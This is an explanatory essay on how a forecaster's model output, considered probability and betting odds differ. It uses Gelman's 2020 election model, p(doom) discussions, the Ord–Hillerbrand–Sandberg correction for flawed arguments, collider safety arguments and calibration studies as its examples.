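# How a forecaster's model of the world relates to the odds they would bet at

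## The model's answer, the considered probability and the betting odds

A probability forecast attaches a number, from 0 to 1 or from 0% to 100%, to an event that may or may not happen. Meteorologists and election analysts publish such numbers, bookmakers quote prices that imply them, and people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence ask one another for them in conversation. A forecaster who has worked through a question can hold several numbers for the same event at once, because an argument may point firmly to one answer while the person who made it still doubts that it is sound. People often confuse three of them:

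- The model output is the probability that follows if the forecaster's model or argument is correct. The model may be a computer simulation or a chain of reasoning in someone's head.
- The considered probability is what the forecaster believes after allowing for errors in the model, for things it leaves out and for the opinions of other people. Many writers call it an all-things-considered view.
- The betting odds are the price at which the forecaster would actually take a bet. That price depends on belief, and also on the stakes, the payoffs and who is on the other side.

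*Forecast betting odds* (Gelman, 2020) discusses a model of the 2020 American presidential election that the statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues built for The Economist. In June of that year, the model gave Joe Biden an 88% chance of beating Donald Trump. It did not account for the chance that either party would replace its candidate, so Gelman cut the figure to 80% before comparing it with the market. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, implied a chance of about 53%. A $1,000 bet on Biden there would have earned $840 if he won, so at Gelman's 80% the expected profit was 0.80 × $840 − 0.20 × $1,000 = $472.

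Gelman's own betting odds were separate from the 53% price on offer. He wrote that if he were going to bet, he would use his model's odds, and that he would put more work into the model before betting a lot. He would not have offered both sides of the bet at 80%, because a person who does that without charging a margin can lose to anyone with inside information. The blog post *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) points out that bookmakers' prices combine a forecast with a guess at what will draw equal money to each side.

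Gelman's 80% corrected for one missing factor but did not move towards the bettors' odds. He granted that the gap might mean the bettors knew more than he did, but he thought the memory of 2016 had swayed them too much. A forecaster who trusted the market more would have given a probability well below 80%. Biden's win in November does little to show which probability was better, since events with a 53% chance also happen about half the time. Later in the campaign, when the model gave Trump a 1-in-20 chance, Gelman wrote that he did not fully believe those numbers either. In remarks quoted by National Review, he explained that the model looked overconfident when he ran it on past data, and that he and his colleagues had not designed it for outcomes that far from the middle.

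Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a bill will pass a legislature by the end of the year. She marks the declared supporters and opponents, uses past votes to estimate each undecided member's chance of voting yes, and simulates the vote many times. The bill wins a majority in 98% of the simulations, so the model output is 98%. That figure assumes that a vote takes place, and it does not account for the possibility that the leadership never schedules one, that a scandal breaks up the coalition, or that she misread what some members meant by their promises. Her considered probability should be lower than 98%, by an amount that depends on how much she trusts the count and how likely the bill is to pass if the count is wrong.

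### Credence, odds and log-odds

Philosophers use the word credence for a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Elizabeth Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, puts her credence that she will go to the gym later in the day at around 0.8 and her credence that the sun will rise tomorrow at 0.9999 or more. The analyst's considered probability is her credence that the bill will pass. The 98% is the conditional probability that the bill will pass given that the vote count is right. Gelman made the same distinction when he wrote that he did believe his election probabilities, and that they were conditional on the model.

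In the traditional analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a person's credence in an event is *p* if *p* is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who will pay at most 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The analysis measures prices in utility, meaning how much the person values the payoff, because a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

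Betting odds are a rough measure of a person's credence, but they don't define it. A person may refuse to bet at all, or may bet to mislead others about what they think. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who has beliefs about which mountain stands across the valley but no preferences, and so no price for any bet. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach instead identify credence with the price a person regards as fair, whether or not they would enter the bet. On that reading, a person's considered probability can still differ from their betting odds, because the price they think fair may not be the price they would take.

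Odds compare the chance that an event happens with the chance that it does not:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*), and in reverse, *p* = odds / (1 + odds)

A probability of 80% means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1 in favour. A bettor at those odds risks $4 to win $1. The bill's 98% means odds of 0.98/0.02, or 49 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, 50% is zero and certainty is infinitely far away.

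| Probability | Odds in favour | Chance it does not happen | Log-odds (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 in 2 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1 in 5 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 in 10 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 1 in 20 | 2.94 |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | 1 in 50 | 3.89 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 1 in 100 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 |

In log-odds, the gap between 99% and 99.9% is slightly wider than the gap between 50% and 90%, though it is less than one percentage point. Log-odds are useful because of how forecasters update on evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, a forecaster multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it is not. Multiplying odds means adding log-odds, so evidence with a given ratio moves a forecaster the same distance in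 log-odds from any starting point. A ratio of ten, for example, takes a forecaster from 50% to about 91%, or from 99% to about 99.9%.

Small doubts also change the odds more when a forecast is near 0% or 100%. If doubt about the model lowers a forecast from 60% to 58%, the odds fall from 1.5:1 to about 1.4:1. Lowering a 99.9% forecast by the same two percentage points cuts the odds from 999:1 to about 47:1.

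### Inside view and outside view

Forecasters often use two terms from psychology, "inside view" and "outside view", to describe the step from a model's answer to a considered one. The terms originally had a narrower meaning. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes leading a team in the 1970s that was writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year's work, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took eight more years to finish.

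The two-year estimates came from the inside view, in which the team looked at its own outline, chapters and pace. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, which starts from how often something happened in a class of similar cases. Forecasters call that frequency a base rate and the class a reference class. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traced overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view because it anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. Kahneman called the close match in the curriculum case a fluke. He based his argument on the many ways plans can fail, each too improbable to foresee, which together make some failure likely. He advised starting from the base rate and adjusting for what is special about the case.

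Firmer evidence comes from a study summarised in LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View*. On average, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. Asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they answered one day before. Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasting tournaments, and Dan Gardner applied the idea to politics. Their *Ten commandments for aspiring superforecasters* (people with outstanding records in such tournaments) advises balancing the inside and outside views. They argue that no event is wholly unique, and a passage that Farnam Street quotes describes superforecasters looking for comparison classes even for a standoff between a new Greek government and its creditors.

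For the bill, the vote count is the inside view, and the outside view is the share of bills at the same stage that passed by the end of the year. That share depends on which bills are counted. Bills with a declared majority probably pass more often than those that reach the floor late in an election year, and this bill may belong to both groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls arguing over which group to use "reference class tennis". He objects that the outside view's success with students' essays is little evidence that it can forecast new technology, because students' essays resemble their earlier essays far more closely than the internet resembles the invention of agriculture.

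The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* explains that people also use the two terms to contrast the view someone reaches by their own reasoning with the view they hold after accounting for the fact that others disagree. This use doesn't depend on base rates. An inside view in this sense is also called an independent impression. *Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) defines it as what a person would believe if they considered other people's reasons but not the mere fact that those people hold their beliefs. The same view can be outside in one sense and inside in the other. If the analyst looks up the passage rate for similar bills and consults nobody, her conclusion is an outside view in Kahneman's sense but an inside view in the second sense. If she drops her own count and adopts a colleague's, the labels swap.

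In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed the things he had heard people call an outside view in conversations about AI. Besides reference classes, the list included trend extrapolation, deference to large groups, correction for suspected bias, and the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. His list for "inside view" also included deference, but to a trusted few. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both lists.

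Kokotajlo recommended dropping both terms, chiefly because a listener who hears "on the outside view, this is unlikely" cannot tell whether the speaker has a dataset or only a sense that the idea is weird. He also thought people were using the good reputation of reference-class forecasting to support methods that had not earned it. His rough impression was that only a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class at all. The vagueness had also encouraged forecasters to combine outside and inside views using intuitive weights, which Kokotajlo said was neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of the tournaments. He wanted people to name the method instead, with phrases such as "I'm deferring to the markets" or "my independent impression is".

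A reviewer of the post replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody wants to give those up, and that the habit of taking the outside view had often improved the reviewer's own predictions. Another reader kept the terms to contrast reasoning from patterns with reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice, to stop and ask what one means by the term, very sensible, but stood by his own advice. Either policy would work for most conversations. The old terms are a poor fit for tracking a probability from one stage to the next, because "inside view" can mean a model output, an independent impression that already includes base rates, or a forecast made without base rates, and these may be different numbers.

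### Misread numbers in talk of AI risk

The confusion is easy to find in discussions of p(doom), an informal name for someone's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In *When people ask for your P(doom)*, a thread on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, someone asked whether people give their inside view or their betting odds. One reader took "betting odds" literally and answered that a bettor should treat any doom that kills them as impossible, since they could never enjoy the winnings. The asker had used the term without a wager in mind, to mean a person's actual belief after factoring in other people's opinions, which is the considered probability. "Inside view" meant the model output, which is what a person's models predict before factoring in those opinions or the possibility of being completely wrong.

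Taken literally, the odds a person would bet at can be very different from the probability they believe. Another participant imagined someone who thinks they have a 20% chance of dying in a car accident and does not care what happens to their money afterwards. A contract that pays $100 on their death has an expected payout of $20, yet they should refuse to buy it for $10. An observer who inferred their belief from what they would pay would put it near 0%.

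Other answers in the thread added to the confusion. One person usually gave a "signaling answer" that was neither an estimate nor a possible bet. Another gave 0.999 for their own death, 0.15 for most humans dying along with them and 0.8 for humanity being wiped out within a few hundred years. Those are three different events, and Isaac King (2024) complained in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that the term can likewise refer to death from AI within ten years, within two hundred years, or shortly after someone builds a sufficiently advanced AI, and that these could have very different probabilities.

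In *Are we misreporting p(doom)s?*, a forum user called laserfiche wrote that every future they could imagine in which AI development continues turned out badly. They still reported a p(doom) of 50%, to leave room for what they did not know or had not considered, and worried that listeners would take this to mean that half of the scenarios work out. Here the model output is 100% and the considered probability is 50%. Laserfiche compared the figure to a weather forecast, assuming that a stated chance of rain is the share of simulations that produced rain. But weather services commonly correct that share against past results before they publish it, so a published chance of rain is more like laserfiche's 50% than the 100%.

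Someone who hears only "50%" cannot distinguish laserfiche from a person in whose model half of the futures turn out well. If a critic found a serious mistake in the argument for catastrophe, laserfiche would have reason to revise the estimate a great deal, while the other person, who never relied on that argument alone, might barely change theirs. Conversely, two people who report 95% and 50% may accept every step of the same argument and differ only in how much they trust it.

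Confusing the two numbers can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a charity will have to lay off staff if the bill fails, and its director hears "98%" from the analyst. The risk of layoffs is 1 in 50 if that is the analyst's considered probability, but 1 in 10 if it is the raw vote count and the analyst would, on reflection, believe 90%. The director could just as easily make the opposite mistake by hearing "90%", assuming it came straight from a model, and subtracting another ten points for safety when the analyst had already made that allowance.

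## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

The analyst's 98% for the bill holds only if her vote count is right, and the count doesn't include the chance that it is wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg gave a formula for accounting for that chance. They had in mind asteroid impacts and particle-accelerator accidents, for which experts often publish very small probabilities, but the formula works for any forecast.

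Write X for the event, A for the claim that the argument is sound and ¬A for the claim that it is not. Exactly one of A and ¬A is true, so X can come about in two ways that never overlap, and their probabilities add:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

The chance that A and X are both true is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of X given A, written P(X|A). The same goes for ¬A, which gives

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

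Here P(X|A) is the model output. P(¬A) is the residual probability, which covers the cases where the model is wrong or leaves out something that matters, and P(X|¬A) is the probability of the event in those cases. An argument can allow for the failure of one of its parts, for instance by including two routes to the same step, but it cannot fully allow for its own failure, so the forecaster has to supply P(A) and P(X|¬A) from outside the argument.

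Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks the catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and calls that one in a thousand too. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The answer is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the term for a flawed argument, so if the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be about a thousand times more likely to have been flawed than sound. Even if the report had put the chance of catastrophe at zero, the reader's estimate would still be about one in a million.

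Ord and colleagues also applied the method to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take such reports at face value, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's number.

For the bill, suppose the analyst gives her vote count an 80% chance of being sound and thinks the bill would have a 30% chance if it is not. (How to choose that 30% is a problem of its own.) Her considered probability is

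0.98 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.784 + 0.060 = 0.844

or about 84%. The odds fall from 49:1 to a little over 5:1. Running more simulations would hardly help her, because even a count that gave 100% would bring the total only to 86%. If she phoned the undecided members and came to trust the count at 95%, the same 98% would give her about 95%.

### Why the correction matters most near 0 and 1

Since P(A) = 1 − P(¬A), the formula can be rearranged to show how far the forecast moves:

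P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

Allowing for a flaw in the argument moves a forecast by at most P(¬A), the probability that the argument is flawed. If that probability is 1%, the forecast moves by at most one percentage point, which matters little at 60% but a great deal at 99.9999%. The table assumes a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 50% chance of the event if it is.

| Model output | Considered probability | Chance of a miss, by the model | Chance of a miss, corrected | Ratio |
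|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59.9% | 40% | 40.1% | 1.003 |
| 90% | 89.6% | 10% | 10.4% | 1.04 |
| 99% | 98.5% | 1% | 1.49% | 1.5 |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 99.9999% | 99.5% | 0.0001% | 0.5% | 5,000 |

Once a model's probability passes 99.9%, raising it further barely raises the considered probability, because the remaining doubt is about the model itself. Likewise, the considered probability barely falls as the model's probability gets closer to zero. Whether the correction is worth making depends on the stakes. Ord and colleagues note that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same extra chance of a house fire does not.

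The blogger Scott Alexander reached the same conclusion using an election as his example. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), he imagined that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had built a model giving the incumbent a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of winning, and that a reader had no other information. He said his own confidence would be much lower, because confused models, fatal bugs in the code, and staff swapping the candidates' names when they publish the result each happen more often than one time in a billion. If the reader gives the model a 99% chance of being sound and the race would otherwise be a coin toss, the incumbent's chance is about 99.5%.

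One objection is that an error could go either way. A bug might, for example, have hidden the fact that the incumbent's true chance was 999,999,999,999 in a trillion. Alexander answered that a forecaster who knows nothing starts at 50% and needs strong evidence to move far from it, so a flaw in the evidence sends the forecast back towards 50%. He added that if a man reported hallucinating an angel who gave the incumbent a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance, nobody would adopt that number on the grounds that it was as likely to be too low as too high. Ord and colleagues had already answered the same objection with arithmetic. When P(X|A) is extremely low, practically any value of P(X|¬A) is higher, so doubt about the argument can only raise the estimate, and when P(X|A) is extremely high, doubt lowers it.

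Lotteries are an exception. If Bob holds one of a billion tickets, his chance of winning is one in a billion, and a reader who suspects the draw is rigged has no reason to think it is rigged for Bob. P(X|¬A) therefore equals P(X|A), so the bracket in the rearranged formula is zero and the estimate needs no correction. Alexander did find a loophole in his own example. A lottery commissioner might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways. The chance of that is probably higher than one in a billion, so it would account for most of Bob's chance of "winning".

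Alexander's example of someone who skipped the correction came from a creationist website. Its author calculated the odds against the proteins of a living cell coming together by chance, and concluded that the odds were 10 to the power 4,478,296 to 1 that God had created the cell. Alexander allowed that the arithmetic might be correct for that particular random process. The mistake was to treat the result as the probability that life could arise without God, without allowing for the chance that the random process was the wrong description of how life began.

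### Theory, model and calculation

P(A) is hard to estimate all at once. Risk analysts usually split their doubts into model uncertainty, which is doubt about a model's structure, and parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers put into it. Ord and colleagues thought this split too crude, since it has no place for a slip in the arithmetic or a failure of the science behind the model. They divided A into three conditions:

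- The theory (T) is adequate. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory would be Newton's mechanics or general relativity.
- The model (M) is adequate. The model applies the theory to this asteroid, with its position, speed and mass, and includes or ignores the pull of other planets.
- The calculation (C) is correct.

They asked for adequacy because a false theory can be good enough for the job. Newtonian mechanics will do for most asteroids but not for the orbits of electrons. An argument is sound if all three conditions hold, and if slips in calculation are independent of the other two, then

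P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The analyst's 80% could come from a 92% chance that past votes are a good guide to future ones, a 90% chance that she has applied that idea properly to this bill, and a 97% chance that her spreadsheet is right. These multiply to 0.803, although none of the three doubts looks serious alone.

There are historical examples of each kind of failure. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric. A search routine in Java's standard libraries had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was a failure of the model. Its designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at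 20 to 40 million years from its temperature and the conduction of heat. The fault lay in the theory, because nobody had yet discovered radioactive heating.

To estimate how often papers are seriously flawed, Ord and colleagues began with retractions. Journals in the medical database MEDLINE had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. Using a statistical model, Cokol and colleagues estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treated this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because a journal retracts a paper only when somebody notices a nontrivial flaw.

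There were no reliable statistics on arithmetic errors in risk assessments, so *Probing the Improbable* used data from hospitals, where a mistake can kill. Across several studies, a median of about 5% of drug administrations involved an error, and between 15% and 40% of those errors were wrong doses, which makes roughly one or two wrong doses per hundred administrations. The paper assumed that risk analysts are more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggested a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. By comparison, about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flaws, and audits found errors in around 88% of spreadsheets in real use.

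These rates are at best a rough guide to P(¬A), because the formula needs the chance of a flaw big enough to change the answer. Most of the flawed statistics were rounding and transcription errors, and a spreadsheet with a mistake may still give nearly the right total. The 11% and the 88% therefore overstate that chance for a typical forecast, while the retraction rate probably understates it. For a careful, well-checked argument, one in a billion is not defensible, but any figure from one in a thousand to one in a hundred is, and leaves the main conclusion unchanged.

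### The Large Hadron Collider

Critics of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, thought it might turn the Earth into an exotic substance called strange matter. An influential safety analysis put that risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had around 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis had calculated.

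The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. Five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could have observed anything else, since people exist only on planets that survived. They corrected for this and estimated a risk below one in a trillion per year, which was even lower than the original estimate. The RHIC case is good evidence that P(¬A) is not tiny for arguments of this kind, though a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

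The official LHC study by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. Commenters on the forum LessWrong had proposed numbers such as 10⁻²⁵, reasoning that cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions countless times. Alexander replied that someone who is 99% sure of the cosmic-ray argument can use it to cut their estimate by a factor of a hundred at most. Giddings and Mangano recognised that the simple version of the argument was flawed, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth while one made in the collider might not.

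Ord and colleagues asked how low the probabilities would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster must stay below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety report has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a number that low. They concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the report.

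That conclusion depends heavily on P(X|¬A), for which nobody had a good estimate. A physicist could reply that finding a mistake in a safety report is no evidence that colliders destroy planets, and that 0.15% is far too high for a disaster that needs several speculative ideas to be true at once. In partial reply, Ord's team agreed that no one should worry about dropping a pencil, because there is no plausible way for it to end the world and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to. For colliders, though, physicists had described specific mechanisms and taken them seriously enough to study. That justifies more concern than a pencil does, but it does not settle whether the right number is 1% or one in a million. The collider has since run for years without incident, but that does not rule out a risk as small as one in ten million.

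A second, independent argument is the best way to reduce the remaining doubt. Suppose the report that estimated one in a billion had another argument that reached the same answer by a separate route and also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is still one in a thousand, the total is about 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁹, or two in a billion, which is 500 times lower than the estimate with one argument.

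Giddings and Mangano first argued that black holes would evaporate almost at once. If that is wrong, any stable black hole should keep its electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have been trapped inside the Earth long ago. If that is wrong too, either black holes would grow too slowly to matter or they would already have destroyed the white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers still observe.

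The weak point is the assumption that the arguments fail independently. Suppose the two arguments in the one-in-a-billion example share an assumption that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being false. The probability that both fail is then about 10⁻⁴, and the estimate rises back to roughly one in ten million, however good the rest of each argument is. Arguments that come from the same research group or rely on the same theory of gravity can fail together.

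### When extreme probabilities are justified

Extreme probabilities can still be reasonable, such as a chance below one in a million of winning a large lottery. People disagree about which other claims justify such numbers, and they have mostly used arithmetic as the test case.

Yudkowsky argued in *Infinite Certainty* (2008) that nobody should be completely sure even that 2 + 2 = 4. The equation is exactly true, but his belief in it depends on his memory and his brain, and either could be faulty. Under his proposed test for stated confidence, someone who is 99.99% sure of something is claiming that they could make 10,000 independent statements, each equally secure, and be wrong about once. He thought 2 + 2 = 4 might pass, but doubted that "53 is a prime number" would if each statement needed its own fresh method of checking. A confidence of 99.9999% would require a million statements, which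 he calculated would take a year of talking for 16 hours a day.

Another reason he never used a probability of exactly 1 was that it means infinite log-odds, so no evidence can change the mind of someone who assigns it to a claim.

Yudkowsky's evidence about primes was a chat that de Blanc (2008) published under the same title. De Blanc asked a friend to agree to pay $100 if he ever found out that 7 was not prime. The friend agreed, then accepted the same terms for 11, 13 and a string of other numbers, while correctly refusing 27, 33, 39 and 49. He then accepted 51, which is 3 × 17, and protested that he had been awake since the previous day.

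The story is weaker evidence than it seems. A composite number has a prime factor no bigger than its square root, and the square root of 53 is less than 8, so anyone can check 53 by trying 2, 3, 5 and 7. The friend lost because he stopped checking. His error on 51 shows that a long series of quick answers will include careless ones, but someone who has just done the four divisions for 53 is not giving a quick answer. There may exist 10,000 claims as secure as "53 is prime", of which only one is false, even though no tired human could list them.

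More checks can raise confidence. A commenter on *The dangers of zero and one* considered whether anyone could be 99.99% sure that 1159 is prime. The commenter proposed writing a program to test every divisor, looking the number up in a table, and applying a separate mathematical test by hand. The program would fail less than one time in 1,000 and the table less than one time in 100. If those failures are independent, the chance that both are wrong is already below one in 100,000. The commenter admitted to not having checked whether 1159 is prime, and it is not, because it equals 19 × 61. Any of the three methods would have shown this, and 99.99% confidence would have been a mistake before someone used one of them.

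A LessWrong user called komponisto made the opposing case in *Advancing Certainty* (2010), arguing that people on the forum had become too afraid of overconfidence. Komponisto thought it misleading to imagine a person making a million statements, because the person would get tired and bored. Komponisto preferred to imagine programming one's model of the world into a computer, feeding it the evidence from thousands of cases and counting its errors. The main argument was that doubt about a model is itself a belief and needs reasons as good as any other belief's. Someone who says that 10⁻⁵⁰ is too confident therefore has to explain why. Pointing out that Lord Kelvin was wrong isn't enough, because scientists now know what Kelvin missed and can avoid the same mistake, which komponisto compared to debugging a program.

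The target was a pair of answers Yudkowsky had given about the LHC. He said he could not make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which implies a risk above one in a million. But he also said that a device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him substantially more than the LHC, which implies a risk below one in a million. He acknowledged the inconsistency but did not resolve it. Komponisto would have kept the lower number, arguing that inflating the risk gives a scenario attention that no evidence justifies.

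Readers of the post objected that people do have a reason for general doubt, because experiments have measured how often human brains make errors. One of them suggested that a person who makes one error in 100,000 calculations should never give a probability below 1 in 100,000. This limit is too high, because a wrong calculation about a lottery does not make the ticket a winner. Under Ord's formula the floor is P(¬A) multiplied by P(X|¬A), which can be far lower than the error rate alone. Komponisto's example was a marble statue that waves its arm because all its atoms happen to move the same way. Physicists can calculate an extremely small probability for that, and people's poor results on trivia quizzes would be a bad reason to raise it to 1%. Another commenter added that anyone who saw a statue wave should suspect an elaborate prank, which has a probability of perhaps one in a million.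 The chance of *seeing* a statue wave is therefore much higher than the physicists' figure, even if their calculation is correct.

Komponisto was right that "science has been wrong before" is not enough to set a value for P(¬A). But Komponisto treats past errors as a list that scientists can work through, while P(¬A) depends on the errors nobody has found yet. The rate at which new errors turn up is evidence about how many remain. We can use data to check whether debugging has made experts' confidence more reliable.

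Alexander returned to the subject in a later essay, after people complained that an online calculator of AI risk would not accept probabilities below 0.01%. To illustrate Yudkowsky's test, he wrote that a million predictions about the next century of technology, at 25 a page, would fill 27 volumes the length of *War and Peace*. Someone who claims one-in-a-million confidence expects a single error in the whole set. He also pointed out that anyone who gives an event a tiny probability is committed to views on things they may never have considered. If there is a 1% chance of some breakthrough, and a 1% chance that the breakthrough would make the event happen, then the event has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance by that route alone.

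Alexander thought a forecaster could sometimes justify extreme odds by counting. He imagined 5,000 great theorems that mathematicians have scrutinised for an average of 200 years each, with none overturned. That is a million theorem-years without a failure, so the chance that someone disproves Pythagoras' theorem next year is plausibly around one in a million or less. Lottery odds can be justified by counting equally likely outcomes. But a forecaster can count the wrong thing. About 150 million Americans are eligible to be president, and it would be foolish to conclude that a leading candidate has a 1-in-150-million chance. Alexander advised forecasters to ask whether they are equally confident that their method of counting is right. In most forecasts of single political or technological events, they cannot be that confident.

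### How often near-certain judgements fail

In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested people on general-knowledge questions and looked only at the answers about which they were absolutely sure. As Scott Plous reports in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, those answers were right just 70% to 85% of the time. To rule out confusion about percentages, the researchers ran another experiment in which people chose the likelier of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were correct. Alexander's essay summarised the results of experiments with true-or-false questions:

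| Stated chance of being wrong | Actual share wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 15% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 5% |

The stated chance of error fell by a factor of 10,000, while the actual error rate fell by a factor of four. People who offered extreme odds were right more often, but by much less than they claimed. He found something similar in a survey of about 1,400 LessWrong readers. About 80 were at least 99.9% sure that intelligent aliens exist elsewhere in the galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9% sure that they do not. Whichever group is right, at least 80 of those 250 people, or roughly a third, are wrong.

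Trivia quizzes may exaggerate the problem, since quiz writers like questions that catch people out. But experts also do badly when they estimate quantities. Researchers often ask for a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, and call the share of true values that fall outside these ranges the surprise index. A well-calibrated person would score 2%. A draft report by the US government's Climate Change Science Program (2008) gave scores of between 5% and 50% for such experiments.

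Physicists publish error bars with their measurements, so others can check those error bars later. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared historical values of the fundamental constants with later ones and found that scientists had consistently underestimated their errors. In a much larger study, *Not Normal*, the University of Toronto physicist David Bailey (2016) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. He paired up the measurements of each quantity and divided the gap between each pair by their combined standard uncertainty, σ. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the bell curve most scientists assume, a gap above 5σ would occur about six times in ten million.

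| Measurements | Pairs more than 2σ apart | Pairs more than 5σ apart |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

In most fields, gaps above 2σ are about four times as common as a normal distribution predicts, and gaps above 5σ are tens of thousands of times as common. Ord's formula predicts this pattern. The assumed bell curve is P(X|A), and the excess far from the centre comes from mistakes and effects that the experimenters did not know about. For several years, nobody at a collider near Geneva realised that electric current leaking from local trains was disturbing its magnets. In the biggest disagreement between laboratories, one reported the radioactivity of a water sample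 as 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram, apparently through a simple slip.

A gap between two measurements may come from an error in either one, so the failure rate for a single measurement is lower than the table suggests. The constants in the study include Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure, and the disagreements are less extreme without it. But the table probably misses some errors, because physicists tend to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one.

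Bailey's data also bear on komponisto's claim about debugging. Typical uncertainties in nuclear and particle physics have halved about every 15 years. If physicists had also been getting better at judging their remaining errors, disagreements that are large relative to the stated error bars should have become rarer. But in most fields, measurements made since 2000 show about the same excess of large disagreements as the full set. The properties of stable particles are an exception, though Bailey could not tell whether the newer error bars were better or the newer experiments were just more alike. The six most experienced national laboratories did much better than average on physical standards such as length and mass, but not on chemical analyses such as the amount of mercury in salmon. Specialists seem able to be well calibrated at the extremes on a familiar task, but this does not automatically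 carry over to a related one.

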